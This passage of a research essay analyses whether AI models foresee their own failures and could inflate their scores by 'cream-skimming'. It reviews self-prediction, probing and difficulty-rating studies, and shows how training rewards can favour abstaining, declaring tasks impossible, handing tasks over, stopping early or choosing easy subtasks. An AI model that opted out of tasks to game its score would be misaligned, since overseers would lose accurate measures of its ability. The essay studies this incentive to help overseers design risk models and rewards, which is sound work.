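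### Predictions before and during a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to state the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks. Each model also attempted every task separately. For models that can reason at length before replying, the researchers switched this off, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its prediction.

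Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, as measured by the area under the ROC curve. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones and seemed to distinguish tasks better, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most Claude models were also worse at distinguishing tasks than several Llama and GPT models, so general ability was a poor guide to how well a model predicted its own success.

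Overconfidence protects the overseer if the model declines only the tasks it gives less than a 50% chance of success, because it will then decline too few to raise its score much. But if it has to drop a fixed share of its tasks, adding 20 points to every estimate doesn't change which ones it drops, so the overconfidence offers no protection.

Barkan and colleagues then tested longer work with 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source software. A model could make up to 70 tool calls per task, such as opening a file or running a test, and after each call it again estimated its chance of success. For most of the ten models, the estimates did not improve as the work went on, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to, as surgeons' estimates usually do once they have operated. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked,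 and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Four models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at ranking tasks by their chance of success after submitting their work than after the first tool call.

The Sonnet models got better at ranking tasks by their chance of success over the first few steps, then became worse at it than they had been at the start. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so it differed most between the two groups early on. A Sonnet model that used its stated confidence to decide which tasks to abandon would therefore have made its best choices soon after starting. Models that reason at length were no less overconfident than the others and no better at ranking tasks.

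The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, so the pattern may differ in current ones. A more basic limitation is that the experiments did not compare the models' predictions with those of a risk model. An AI model that had learned only that long, intricate tasks tend to fail would also have beaten chance, and an overseer could have made the same prediction.

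### Whether another model can predict as well

If a model has special knowledge of its own abilities, it should predict its own results better than an unrelated model of similar strength. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They trained each predictor on nearly 10,000 questions, each marked with whether a target model had answered it correctly. The predictor then forecast whether the target would get each of about 3,500 new questions right, without seeing the target's answers.

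| Target | Predictor | Correct forecasts | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B (itself) | 77.6% | 0.747 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B (itself) | 83.1% | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 82.8% | 0.732 |

The percentage of correct forecasts is not very informative, because Llama3-70B answers about 78% of the exam correctly and Qwen2.5-72B about 84%, so a predictor that always forecast success would have done about as well. By area under the curve, a more informative measure, Qwen predicted its own results better than Llama predicted them, but it also predicted Llama's results slightly better than Llama did, perhaps because it is the stronger model. Averaging over both targets cancels out the difference in strength. The average area is 0.755 when the models predict themselves and 0.743 when they predict each other.

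The same calculation for two pairs of smaller models gives advantages of 0.005 and 0.009 for self-prediction. All three advantages are small enough to be due to chance. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about whether they will be right.

When the predictors could also read the target's answer, Qwen judged Llama's answers much more accurately than Llama did, with an area under the curve of 0.875 against 0.788. Knowing the subject apparently helps a model judge an answer more than having written it does.

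Models also tend to fail on the same questions. Without seeing any answers, a predictor trained on the records of eight models made about 2% more correct forecasts than predictors trained on one model's record each. An overseer can therefore learn a good deal about one model's likely failures from the records of others. Such a predictor needs some recalibration before its probabilities are accurate on a new kind of question. When it could see the answers, a predictor trained on MMLU ranked the answers to trivia questions as well as one trained on trivia, but its probabilities were off by about 10 points on average, compared with 2 for the one trained on trivia. Recalibrating it on 5% of the trivia data reduced the error to 3 points.

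### Questions on which models disagree

A comparison like this one can hide self-knowledge. If two models nearly always succeed and fail together, any information one model has about its own chances also predicts the other's. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so they looked separately at the questions that only one model got right.

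The study used probes rather than asking the models for estimates. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, in this case at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. Every probe learned to predict whether one model, the target, would answer correctly. One probe read the target's own activations, and others read the activations of different models given the same question. The main experiments used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

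Over all the questions, probes trained on the target's own activations had no consistent advantage over outside probes. On factual questions where the models disagreed, they did better in all nine combinations of model and question set. Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage at about 5%, meaning that the target's own probe closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. When the possible outside predictors include a larger model with 32 billion parameters, most of the differences in area under the curve are between 0.015 and 0.034. For the model Gemma on one set of trivia questions, the best outside probe scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, and Gemma's own probe scored about 0.53.

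On mathematics problems, outside probes did as well as the target's own or better. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on its structure, which any model can detect, whereas success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has memorised. On factual questions, the advantage of the target's own probes was close to zero in the early layers of each network and grew in the later ones, as expected if it reflects an attempt to recall a fact. With the larger model included, this advantage remained significant for every target on two of the three factual sets, but for only one target on the third.

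Testing on disagreements puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. On each of these questions, one model was right and the other wrong, so anything the outside model's activations reveal about its own chances is misleading about the target's. The gap is therefore good evidence that activations contain something specific to each model, but it may exaggerate how much the target's own activations add. Disagreements also make up only a fifth to a quarter of the questions, so a model choosing among all its tasks would gain less from this knowledge than the gap suggests.

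### Accuracy by subject

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict nine kinds of behaviour. Most of these, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, have nothing to do with success at a task. The relevant test here is Capability, in which a model predicts its accuracy in each of 23 MMLU subjects. There were 12 entrants from nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, because some models were run both with and without reasoning. Each figure below is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the predictions were useless.

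| Source of the prediction | All nine behaviours | Accuracy by subject |
|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, given only a description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the same questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Average of what other models predicted about themselves | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Average of other models' measured results | 0.53 | 0.83 |

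Other models' predictions about themselves thus fitted a model's behaviour better than its own predictions did. Some of that lead comes from averaging, because the errors of several predictors partly cancel out. Comparing a model's predictions about itself with its predictions about "AI agents in general" is fairer, since a single model gives both answers. For accuracy, the two correlations are 0.43 and 0.40, and with only 23 subjects the difference means little. Models did predict higher accuracy for themselves than for AI agents in general, which fits the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found.

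The most successful predictor in the table never consults the model at all. Blandfort and Pawar use it to estimate how much there is for a model to know about itself:

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's results and the average results of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. The share is about 0.04 for accuracy by subject. The same subjects are hard for different models, so even perfect self-knowledge would add almost nothing at this level. The share is as high as 0.97 on tests of whether models break a company's rules when a customer presses them.

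Two models might both answer 70% of chemistry questions correctly but fail on different ones, and the disagreements that Ashuach and colleagues counted suggest that this is common. The 4% figure therefore applies to an agent that chooses between subjects, and does not limit what an agent might know about individual tasks within a subject.

In one of the nine tests, which concerns opting out, the model plays an airline's customer service agent, and the researchers count how often it transfers a customer to a human. Models' predictions about their own transfers had a correlation of 0.22 with what they did, compared with 0.21 for other models' self-predictions. These figures are rough because the test had only seven conditions and the models saw only how each conversation began. But they give an overseer little reason to ask a model which tasks it will hand over instead of counting its transfers.

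Models predicted their own behaviour better when they saw a record of some of it, but the improvement didn't depend on self-knowledge. Their predictions of the rest had a correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour across the tests, compared with 0.28 for a separate model given the same record. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models, each on its own record. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour used in training, but the training also changed that behaviour, so some of the improved predictions described the model as it was before training. An overseer who trains a model to forecast its failures would have to measure those failures again afterwards.

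### Knowing one's answer and knowing whether it is right

The clearest sign of privileged self-knowledge comes from a study of explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. A second model then guessed how the first would answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

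(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The models scored between 11% and 37%. Any sensible explanation might have helped, so Mayne and colleagues also swapped in explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful in all five families they tested, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the scores were 35.9% with the model's own explanation and 31.7% with another model's. Explanations from other families therefore provided 88% to 95% of the benefit.

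Part of the advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning. The Gemma models, which produce no written reasoning, also had an advantage, but it was the smallest of the five.

This kind of self-knowledge has limited use in cream-skimming. Mayne and colleagues had the second model predict which answer the first would give, not whether the answer would be right. A model may be able to report that it gives heavy weight to a patient's age without knowing whether doing so leads it to the correct diagnosis.

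### Self-ratings after allowing for difficulty

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the test for incremental information described earlier. It tested 12 models on questions from 38 kinds of task, including programming, science, translation and moral judgement, and divided the tasks into a standard set and a hard set. After answering each question, each model rated itself from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other scales, such as how much effort the question took and how able it was to answer.

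Models' ratings of effort and ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as their confidence ratings did. One reason may be that models gave the maximum confidence rating 37% of the time, so confidence can't distinguish between those answers. They gave the lowest effort rating only 6% of the time.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether the self-ratings added anything to an outside estimate of difficulty. They had Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12 models, rate how hard each question would be for a typical language model and, in a separate run, for a typical college graduate. They then compared a formula that predicted success from Opus's ratings alone with a formula that also used one of the self-ratings. Opus's ratings serve as the risk model here. The researchers repeated the comparison with only question length in place of Opus's ratings, as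 a cruder risk model.

They measured the improvement in McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for a formula that gives every question the same chance of success and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Self-rating added | Standard tasks, given length | Standard tasks, given Opus's ratings | Hard tasks, given length | Hard tasks, given Opus's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.097 | 0.008 | 0.095 | 0.006 |
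| Ability | 0.065 | 0.008 | 0.078 | 0.009 |
| Confidence | 0.061 | 0.010 | 0.072 | 0.010 |

When Opus's ratings replaced the question's length in the formula, the self-ratings contributed 84% to 94% less. The remaining contribution was statistically significant for most models on standard tasks. On hard tasks it was less dependable. Self-rated ability remained significant for most models whichever of Opus's ratings the formula used, but self-rated effort was significant for only six of the 12 when the formula included both of Opus's ratings. Even ratings of how pleasant a question was added 0.003 to 0.004, so part of the remaining contribution may come from differences between kinds of task that Opus's ratings missed, rather than from the model's judgement of its own answer.

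Effort lost the most, perhaps because the models agreed more about it than about confidence. On a scale where 1 means that all 12 models rank the tasks identically, agreement was above 0.8 for effort and just under 0.6 for confidence. An effort rating seems to reflect mostly how hard the task is for models in general, which another model can also estimate.

The models gave these ratings after answering, so the ratings include any information gained while working. They show what information a model could use if it were allowed to withdraw an answer, but they probably overstate how much it has when deciding whether to begin.

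Bhattacharyya and colleagues examined that earlier decision in a separate experiment on the hard tasks. Models first considered their confidence, effort and ability, and could then decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% of the questions right when it had to answer them all, and 41.5% of those it chose to answer. The figures for DeepSeek V3.2 were 38.2% and 53.4%. Gemini 3 Flash's advance ratings were informative about difficulty, but it made little use of them when choosing which questions to answer, and its accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 53.2%.

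These gains of 13 and 15 points are in raw success rates. The models' adjusted scores would have risen by less, because a good risk model would have predicted a higher success rate on the easier set of questions left after the models declined hard ones. The experiment shows that some models can choose easier questions in advance, but not how much of that choice an overseer could have predicted.

### Why the results differ

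The studies appear to conflict mostly because they made different comparisons. Barkan and colleagues compared models' predictions with chance, so their measure included all the information a model had about a task. Xiao and colleagues compared the target model with an outside predictor that drew on thousands of the target's graded answers and could already predict most of what the target could. Ashuach and colleagues looked only at cases where information shared between models did not help, and found a small amount of information specific to each model. A model that is good at recognising hard tasks but has almost no information of this kind would produce all three results.

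The kind of task matters too. Programming combines recall, such as remembering how an obscure library works, with reasoning about the structure of a problem. Ashuach and colleagues did not test programming, but their results suggest that self-knowledge would be more useful for the recall than for the reasoning. The methods also measure slightly different things, since a probe can find information that the model would not state or act on.

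### The gap against a crude risk model

Private knowledge can be about the task rather than the model itself. A model that notices contradictory instructions in a programming task has private knowledge if the risk model doesn't account for them, even if any other capable model would notice them too. Private Medicare plans likewise seem to have exploited facts that Medicare had on file but left out of its risk-adjustment formula.

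The figures from Bhattacharyya and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If chances of success vary with standard deviation σ around an average p, knowing them improves the pseudo-R² by about

ΔR² ≈ σ² / (2p(1 − p)H),

where H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the average log loss of a formula that always predicts p. On the hard tasks, the six main models answered about 35% of questions correctly on average. At that rate, the 0.072 that confidence adds to question length corresponds to a σ of about 15 points. The 0.010 that it adds to Opus's ratings corresponds to about 5.

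The 0.80σ rule for free selection implies that a model able to withdraw its least promising answers would gain about 12 points against a risk model based only on question length, and about 4 against one that included Opus's ratings. The better risk model closes 86% of the knowledge gap but removes only about 63% of the gain, because the gap is measured in σ² and the gain is proportional to σ. These figures are averages over many kinds of task, and the rule assumes a normal distribution, which is only approximate for a σ as large as 15 points.

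These models therefore seem to know more about d, the task difficulty that the risk model omits, than about a, their own particular strengths. Selecting on d is the illegitimate kind of selection, but an overseer can reduce d, for example by having a second model rate each task's difficulty before the agent sees it.

A second model can quickly rate the difficulty of an exam question. To rate a long programming task as well as the agent can, it may have to open the same files and run the same code, which could take nearly as much compute as starting the task. If the agent may still hand the task back after several hours of work, a rating made at the start also won't reflect what the agent has learned since.

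## Whether the knowledge gap grows as AI models become more capable

A more capable model may foresee more about its tasks, which would widen the knowledge gap. But its overseer may have a better risk model by then, which would narrow the gap. The AI will also fail fewer tasks of any given kind, so there will be fewer failures to foresee. Writing the gap as a formula separates these effects.

### What determines the size of the gap

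So far the gap has appeared as σ², the variance of m, where m is the difference between the agent's forecast and the risk model's. In full, it is

G = E[Var(E[y|x,s] | x)].

G is the variance of the agent's forecasts among tasks with the same recorded features x, averaged over all values of x. If the signal s adds nothing to x, all tasks with the same x get the same forecast and G is zero.

When each result is a success or a failure, the total variance is p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate. It splits into three parts:

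p(1 − p) = Var(E[y|x]) + G + E[Var(y|x,s)].

The risk model predicts the first part, the agent can predict a further part, G, and neither can predict the rest, which is luck. In the earlier example of the frail patients, these parts are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.19, which add up to 0.24. No part can be negative, so G cannot exceed the total, p(1 − p). That total is 0.25 at a 50% success rate and about 0.02 at 98%.

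A more accurate signal raises G, because the agent can now predict some of what used to be luck. A better risk model usually lowers G, because it includes information the agent already had. G also depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty, and is zero if they do not vary.

The gap can therefore shrink even as an agent's signal explains a larger share of the variance. Suppose a model succeeds on half its tasks and its signal explains 10% of the variance beyond the risk model. Then G is 0.025 and σ is about 16 points. If its successor succeeds on 90% of the same tasks and its signal explains 20% of that variance, G falls to 0.018 and σ to about 13 points. An agent with a very high success rate can gain little by declining tasks. A model that succeeds 98% of the time would score only +2 even if it predicted every failure and declined all those tasks.

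As models master tasks, however, overseers assign them harder ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, maintains a widely used set of software tasks. When it released the current version, METR (2026) noted that the set already had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Harder tasks bring the success rate back down and raise the limit on G. A model that succeeds on 98% of one-hour tasks and 50% of week-long tasks has almost no room for cream-skimming on the one-hour tasks and a great deal on the week-long ones.

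### Whether stronger models foresee more

The evidence that foresight improves with capability is mixed. Barkan and colleagues saw signs of it in only one of three model families. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) had four models predict yes-or-no facts from rows of data on subjects such as finance and medicine. On tasks where a model predicted well overall, the distance of its probabilities from 50% was also a better guide to which of its answers were right. Part of this link is automatic, because if a model's probabilities are unrelated to the correct answers, its more extreme predictions can't be more reliable than the rest.

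Two studies from Oxford looked for difficulty signals in models' activations using linear probes. A linear probe is the simplest kind of probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted difficulty = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations at one point in the network, usually at the end of the question. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, which chooses the weights and the constant b to minimise the average squared error on problems of known difficulty. The researcher then tests the probe on other problems. Because a weighted sum can do little computation, a successful linear probe is a sign that the network had already computed most of the difficulty estimate.

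The earlier study, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, covered 60 models and three sets of problems. The difficulty ratings came from people's results for competition mathematics and competitive programming, and from other language models' results for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The best probes' rank correlations with the ratings were 0.88 for the mathematics, 0.81 for the programming and 0.58 for GSM8K, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. Correlations were somewhat higher for larger models. According to the fitted trends, a tenfold increase in parameters closed about 10% of the gap to a perfect correlation on the mathematics, 14% on the programming and less than 5% on GSM8K.

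The study concludes that models represent human difficulty more robustly than difficulty for language models. But the sets it compares differ in subject and level as well as in who supplied the results, so the gap may not be due only to whose difficulty was measured. Even a model that represents human difficulty well has no private knowledge of it if its overseer has the same human ratings.

The researchers also followed one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, through outcome-based training on 8,890 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on a separate test rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. They trained new probes at every step. The probes for human difficulty stayed as accurate or improved, while those for GSM8K lost up to half their accuracy in the early and middle layers. The GSM8K ratings reflect how hard the problems were for a collection of other models, so one explanation is that the ratings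 matched the trained model less closely as training went on. If so, an overseer's risk model will go out of date if it relies on older models' results. But the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the run, and the ratings may simply be noisy.

They also tested whether the difficulty signal can affect behaviour. When they shifted the same small model's activations in the "easy" direction, it wrote shorter answers, used more code and solved more problems. This result makes it more plausible that training could teach the model to use the signal, though it doesn't show that the model normally does.

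The second study, by Lugoloobi and colleagues, bears more directly on private knowledge because it used each model's own results. On the competition mathematics problems, linear probes had correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. One of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, can reason at low, medium or high effort, so comparing these levels shows roughly what happens as a model gets stronger. Lugoloobi and colleagues also predicted success from the words in each problem, and this prediction can serve as a crude risk model.

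| GPT-OSS-20B on competition mathematics | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 60% | 78% | 84% |
| Upper limit on the gap, p(1 − p) | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Correlation with own success rate, from activations | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Correlation with own success rate, from words | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Difference between the squared correlations | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

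The last row roughly measures how much more of the variation in success rates the activations explain than the words do. Both this measure and the limit on the gap fall as effort rises. On these problems, then, the model's measurable advantage over a crude risk model shrank as the model got stronger.

Some of the fall may be an artefact. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated each success rate from only five attempts, and a model that solves most problems every time leaves few differences for a probe to predict. The probes also read the activations before the model began to reason. Longer reasoning may give a model more information about its chance of success, but the study did not measure this.

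Another of the study's figures overstates the decline. Averaged over three other sets of mathematics problems, the area under the ROC curve for predicting success fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. Most of that fall comes from one set of 30 problems, only two of which the model failed at high effort. On the largest set, with 5,000 problems, the area was about 0.85 at every level of effort.

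### Human difficulty as a risk model

The stronger argument for a growing gap is that an overseer's risk model would become less accurate if it kept adjusting for what people find hard. As GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, the correlation between human difficulty and the difficulty that the probes predicted for the model fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45.

A well-known predictor of AI performance is still based on how difficult tasks are for humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses the time skilled professionals take to complete each software task, calculated as the geometric mean of successful attempts, or an expert's estimate where there are no reliable times. For each AI model, METR fits a curve that predicts the probability of success from human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that probability is 50%. An overseer could use the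 same curve as a risk model with human time as its only recorded feature. METR last added a model to the current version in May 2026 and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on each mixed task, the variance between tasks is about 0.17, out of a total of 0.25. About two-thirds of the variation in results at this length would then come from differences between tasks that the time people take does not capture, and the rest from luck. If GPT-5 could recognise and decline the tasks it always fails, it would succeed on 75% of the remainder against a prediction of 50%, and score +25.

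These figures are approximate because METR usually runs each task six times, and a model with a 90% chance of success on each run would succeed on all six about half the time. The figures also measure how much there is to know about the tasks' difficulty, not how much of it GPT-5 knows.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. If the time humans take on a task captured everything that mattered about it, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Human time predicted difficulty well over the whole range, but difficulty hardly changed among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, so human time is almost useless for adjusting scores within that range.

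Nguyen and Fithian's improved formula lets difficulty rise unevenly with human time and gives each task its own difficulty, inferred from the results of all the AI models that attempted it. For some models, this moved the estimated time horizons outside their margins of error. In a research note, METR (2026) had thought it relatively unlikely that separating AI difficulty from human time would do so. Even with a separate difficulty for every task, a model's repeated attempts at the same task agreed more than its general ability and the task's difficulty implied. The extra agreement probably comes partly from models' particular strengths and weaknesses, the part of m that earlier sections called a.

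The time a task takes a person is a much weaker predictor of an AI model's success outside software. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings of AI models' work on text-based tasks from across the US economy. People with experience of each job judged about 60% of the work usable without edits. The models were only about 6.6 percentage points less likely to succeed at a task that takes a person ten times as long. If the typical spread in task length is a factor of five, human time explains about 1% of the variance in these results. Some of the remaining variance must come from disagreement between raters, which no AI model could foresee.

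In this study, the relationship between human time and success was almost the same for leading models released in 2025 as for those from 2023 and 2024. Newer models did better on both short and long tasks. Human time was already a poor risk model for these jobs, and there is no sign that it got worse.

### Predictions from other models and past results

Overseers can use AI models to rate the difficulty of tasks instead of relying on human judgement. The advances that make agents more capable also improve these models, and every completed task adds to the overseer's records.

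The most developed system of this kind is ADeLe. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tested it on 15 language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. A language model reads each question and rates it on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences it demands. Most scales run from 0 to 5 or more, and a separate rating covers how hard the answer is to guess. For each model tested, a statistical program then learns from past results which combinations of ratings lead to failure.

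On new questions of a familiar kind, the average area under the curve, weighted towards the more accurate models, was 0.84. A language model trained directly on the text of the questions did equally well, but training it took 300 hours on a specialised processor, while training the program that used the ratings took four seconds on a laptop chip.

Stronger models were not harder to predict. The area was 0.79 for the smallest Llama model and 0.87 for the largest. It was 0.81 for GPT-3.5, 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for o1, a model that reasons at length. But predictions were worse on unfamiliar material. The average area fell to 0.81 when the researchers held back whole tasks and to 0.75 when they held back whole benchmarks. On unfamiliar benchmarks, reasoning models lost between 0.05 and 0.11, while the others lost between 0.01 and 0.06. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the data,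 including a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models. Overseers will often face the same shortage when they give a new model new kinds of work.

*Nature* published a later version of the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. Microsoft's summary of *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether GPT-4o and the largest Llama model would succeed on new tasks. Both models answered about 70% of the original questions correctly, so a forecaster that always predicted success would have been right about as often. These figures don't show the size of the knowledge gap, because the researchers did not test whether the models' own signals would have improved the predictions.

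Other researchers are building on these methods. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) feeds ADeLe's ratings into a program that predicts failure before a model answers. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates difficulty from models' past results and converts it into human completion time, so each benchmark doesn't need a new human study. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) ties ADeLe's levels to estimated success rates in the world's population. Converting difficulty into human terms makes it easier to interpret but doesn't itself help predict which tasks an AI model will fail.

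Past results help most when they come from the same tasks. Ren and colleagues found that the data set a task came from explained only 19% of the variation in how well GPT-4o-mini predicted, so its record on one task was a poor guide to how it would do on another that used the same data. Llama 3.1 8B's results across the data sets explained about half the variation in GPT-4o-mini's. Similarly, Blandfort and Pawar found that other models' results predicted a model's accuracy by subject better than its own predictions did. New tasks have no such results, so the overseer has to pay for some first.

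A developer can also use a probe to read the agent's activations, which turns part of its private knowledge into a recorded feature. This takes little compute because the model only has to process the question once, without writing an answer. But probes also have trouble with unfamiliar tasks. A probe trained on GSM8K predicted success on harder mathematics with an area under the curve of 0.79 for one non-reasoning model, but only 0.54 to 0.66 for GPT-OSS-20B. Probes may also need retraining whenever the model changes. Lee and colleagues found that after one model was trained to imitate a reasoning model, some components that had responded most to easy problems responded most to hard ones.

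Activations reflect the agent's own weaknesses as well as the difficulty of the task, so adjusting for them without restriction would excuse poor work. An outside evaluator, such as a regulator or a customer, may also lack access to them.

### Where the gap is likely to grow

There is much stronger evidence that human difficulty is an inadequate risk model than that AI models' knowledge of case difficulty increasingly exceeds what any overseer's risk model could capture. The gap should shrink on short, repetitive work that models have nearly mastered, because the overseer has plenty of recent results and can afford to have an equally capable model rate each task. It is most likely to grow on long, unfamiliar tasks, where the success rate is nearer 50%, past results are scarce, a good outside rating costs almost as much as an attempt, and the agent learns more about its chances as it works.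 Developers have a strong commercial reason to move their models towards such tasks, so the gap may keep reopening on new work even if it closes on older work.

To find out whether the gap is growing, researchers would have to measure G for several generations of models from the same developer. Each generation would attempt two sets of tasks, one that stays the same and one of new tasks on which that generation succeeds about half the time. The fixed set would show whether the gap closes as models master the work. The new sets would hold the limit on G at about 0.25, so a change in G could not simply reflect a change in the success rate.

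On both sets, researchers should apply the test described earlier with two risk models. The first would use only human completion time. The second would be the best model the overseer could build at the time from past results and the ratings of an equally capable model. If G rose only against the first, overseers could respond by updating their risk models. If G also rose against the second on the new tasks, the knowledge gap would be growing.

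Such a study would need many tasks. Suppose the signal explains an extra 1% of the variance in one generation and 4% in the next. With one attempt per task, researchers would need about 1,700 tasks per generation to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. METR's set has only 228 tasks. ADeLe's has 16,108, but most are exam-style questions, which provide little evidence about what a model learns during a long task.

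## Whether AI trained on outcomes is especially prone to cream-skimming

Foreseeing its failures helps a model raise its score only if it can also keep some of them from counting. Residual selection rests on five premises. The first, that results affect the agent's reward, holds by design in outcome-based training. The second, that the agent can influence which cases count, depends on what the model may do instead of attempting a task and how the overseer scores that alternative.

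### Ways for a model to opt out

| What the model does | Example | When this protects its score |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | Replies that it doesn't know | A wrong answer costs more than no answer |
| Asks for clarification | Asks what the user wants instead of editing the code | The overseer scores edits, and a question isn't an edit |
| Declares the task impossible | Reports that the instructions contradict the tests | The overseer drops such tasks without checking the claim |
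| Hands the task over | Transfers a customer to a human | The overseer doesn't count transfers as failures |
| Stops early | Gives up on a long task after its own tests fail | The overseer leaves unfinished tasks out of the score |
| Chooses subtasks | Tries only the four easiest of ten bugs | The score is the share of attempted fixes that work |
| Spreads effort unevenly | Spends most of a fixed computing budget on promising tasks | The effort would achieve less on the hard tasks |

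Uneven effort is the AI version of parking. The neglected task still counts as a failure, so the model gains only if the effort it saves leads to more successes on other tasks. The other six can remove a likely failure from the score.

An overseer can't simply forbid an AI to ask clarifying questions or report that a task is impossible, because each is sometimes the right thing to do. A programmer who gives an ambiguous instruction would rather answer a question than undo a bad edit, and some tasks really are impossible.

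### Comparing attempts at the same task

Several popular training methods have the model attempt each task many times, and reward each attempt with its result minus the group's average. This is an observed-minus-expected score in which the expected result comes from attempts at the same task, not from a risk model.

Suppose a risk model predicts a 60% chance of success on each of two tasks, but the AI model solves one 90% of the time and the other 30%. The program runs ten attempts at each.

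| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Results of ten attempts | 9 successes, 1 failure | 3 successes, 7 failures |
| **Compared with the risk model** | | |
| Reward for a success or a failure | +0.4 or −0.6 | +0.4 or −0.6 |
| Average reward | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Compared with the same task** | | |
| Reward for a success or a failure | +0.1 or −0.9 | +0.7 or −0.3 |
| Average reward | 0 | 0 |

If the training program discards attempts in which the model opts out, opting out earns zero. Scoring attempts relative to the risk model's prediction gives the hard task an average of −0.3, so training makes the model more likely to opt out of it. This incentive disappears if each attempt is scored relative to the average for the same task, because that average already reflects whatever the model knew about the task's difficulty at the start. Attempts then average zero however hard the task is, and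 the model gains nothing by avoiding it.

Same-task comparison does not adjust for what the model learns during an attempt. Suppose the model's own tests fail while it is attempting the hard task, and its chance of success drops from 30% to 5%. Carrying on now earns 0.05 − 0.3 = −0.25 on average. If the program discards abandoned attempts, giving up earns zero, so training favours giving up.

Comparing attempts at the same task also doesn't correct for which subtasks the model chooses. Suppose the task is to fix ten bugs and the score is the share of attempted fixes that work. In one attempt, the model tries all ten and fixes six, scoring 60%. In another, it tries only the four easiest and fixes them all, scoring 100%. Training compares these two scores, so it strengthens whatever led the model to skip six bugs. If the score were the number of bugs fixed out of ten, the first attempt would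 score higher, with six to the second's four.

The method is also of limited use for judging how good a model is, because the baseline is the model's own average, so a poor model and an excellent one both score zero on average. An overseer who wants to compare two models has to give them the same tasks or return to a risk model.

### The opt-out threshold

Instead of discarding opt-outs, an overseer may give them a fixed score, d. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, an attempt with a chance of success q earns q on average. Subtracting the group's average from both scores leaves the difference between them unchanged, so training favours opting out wherever q is below d. If a success earns s and a failure earns f, the threshold becomes

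q* = (d − f)/(s − f).

| Success | Failure | Opting out | Opting out pays when the chance of success is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% (never) |
| 1 | −1 | −0.9 | 5% |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
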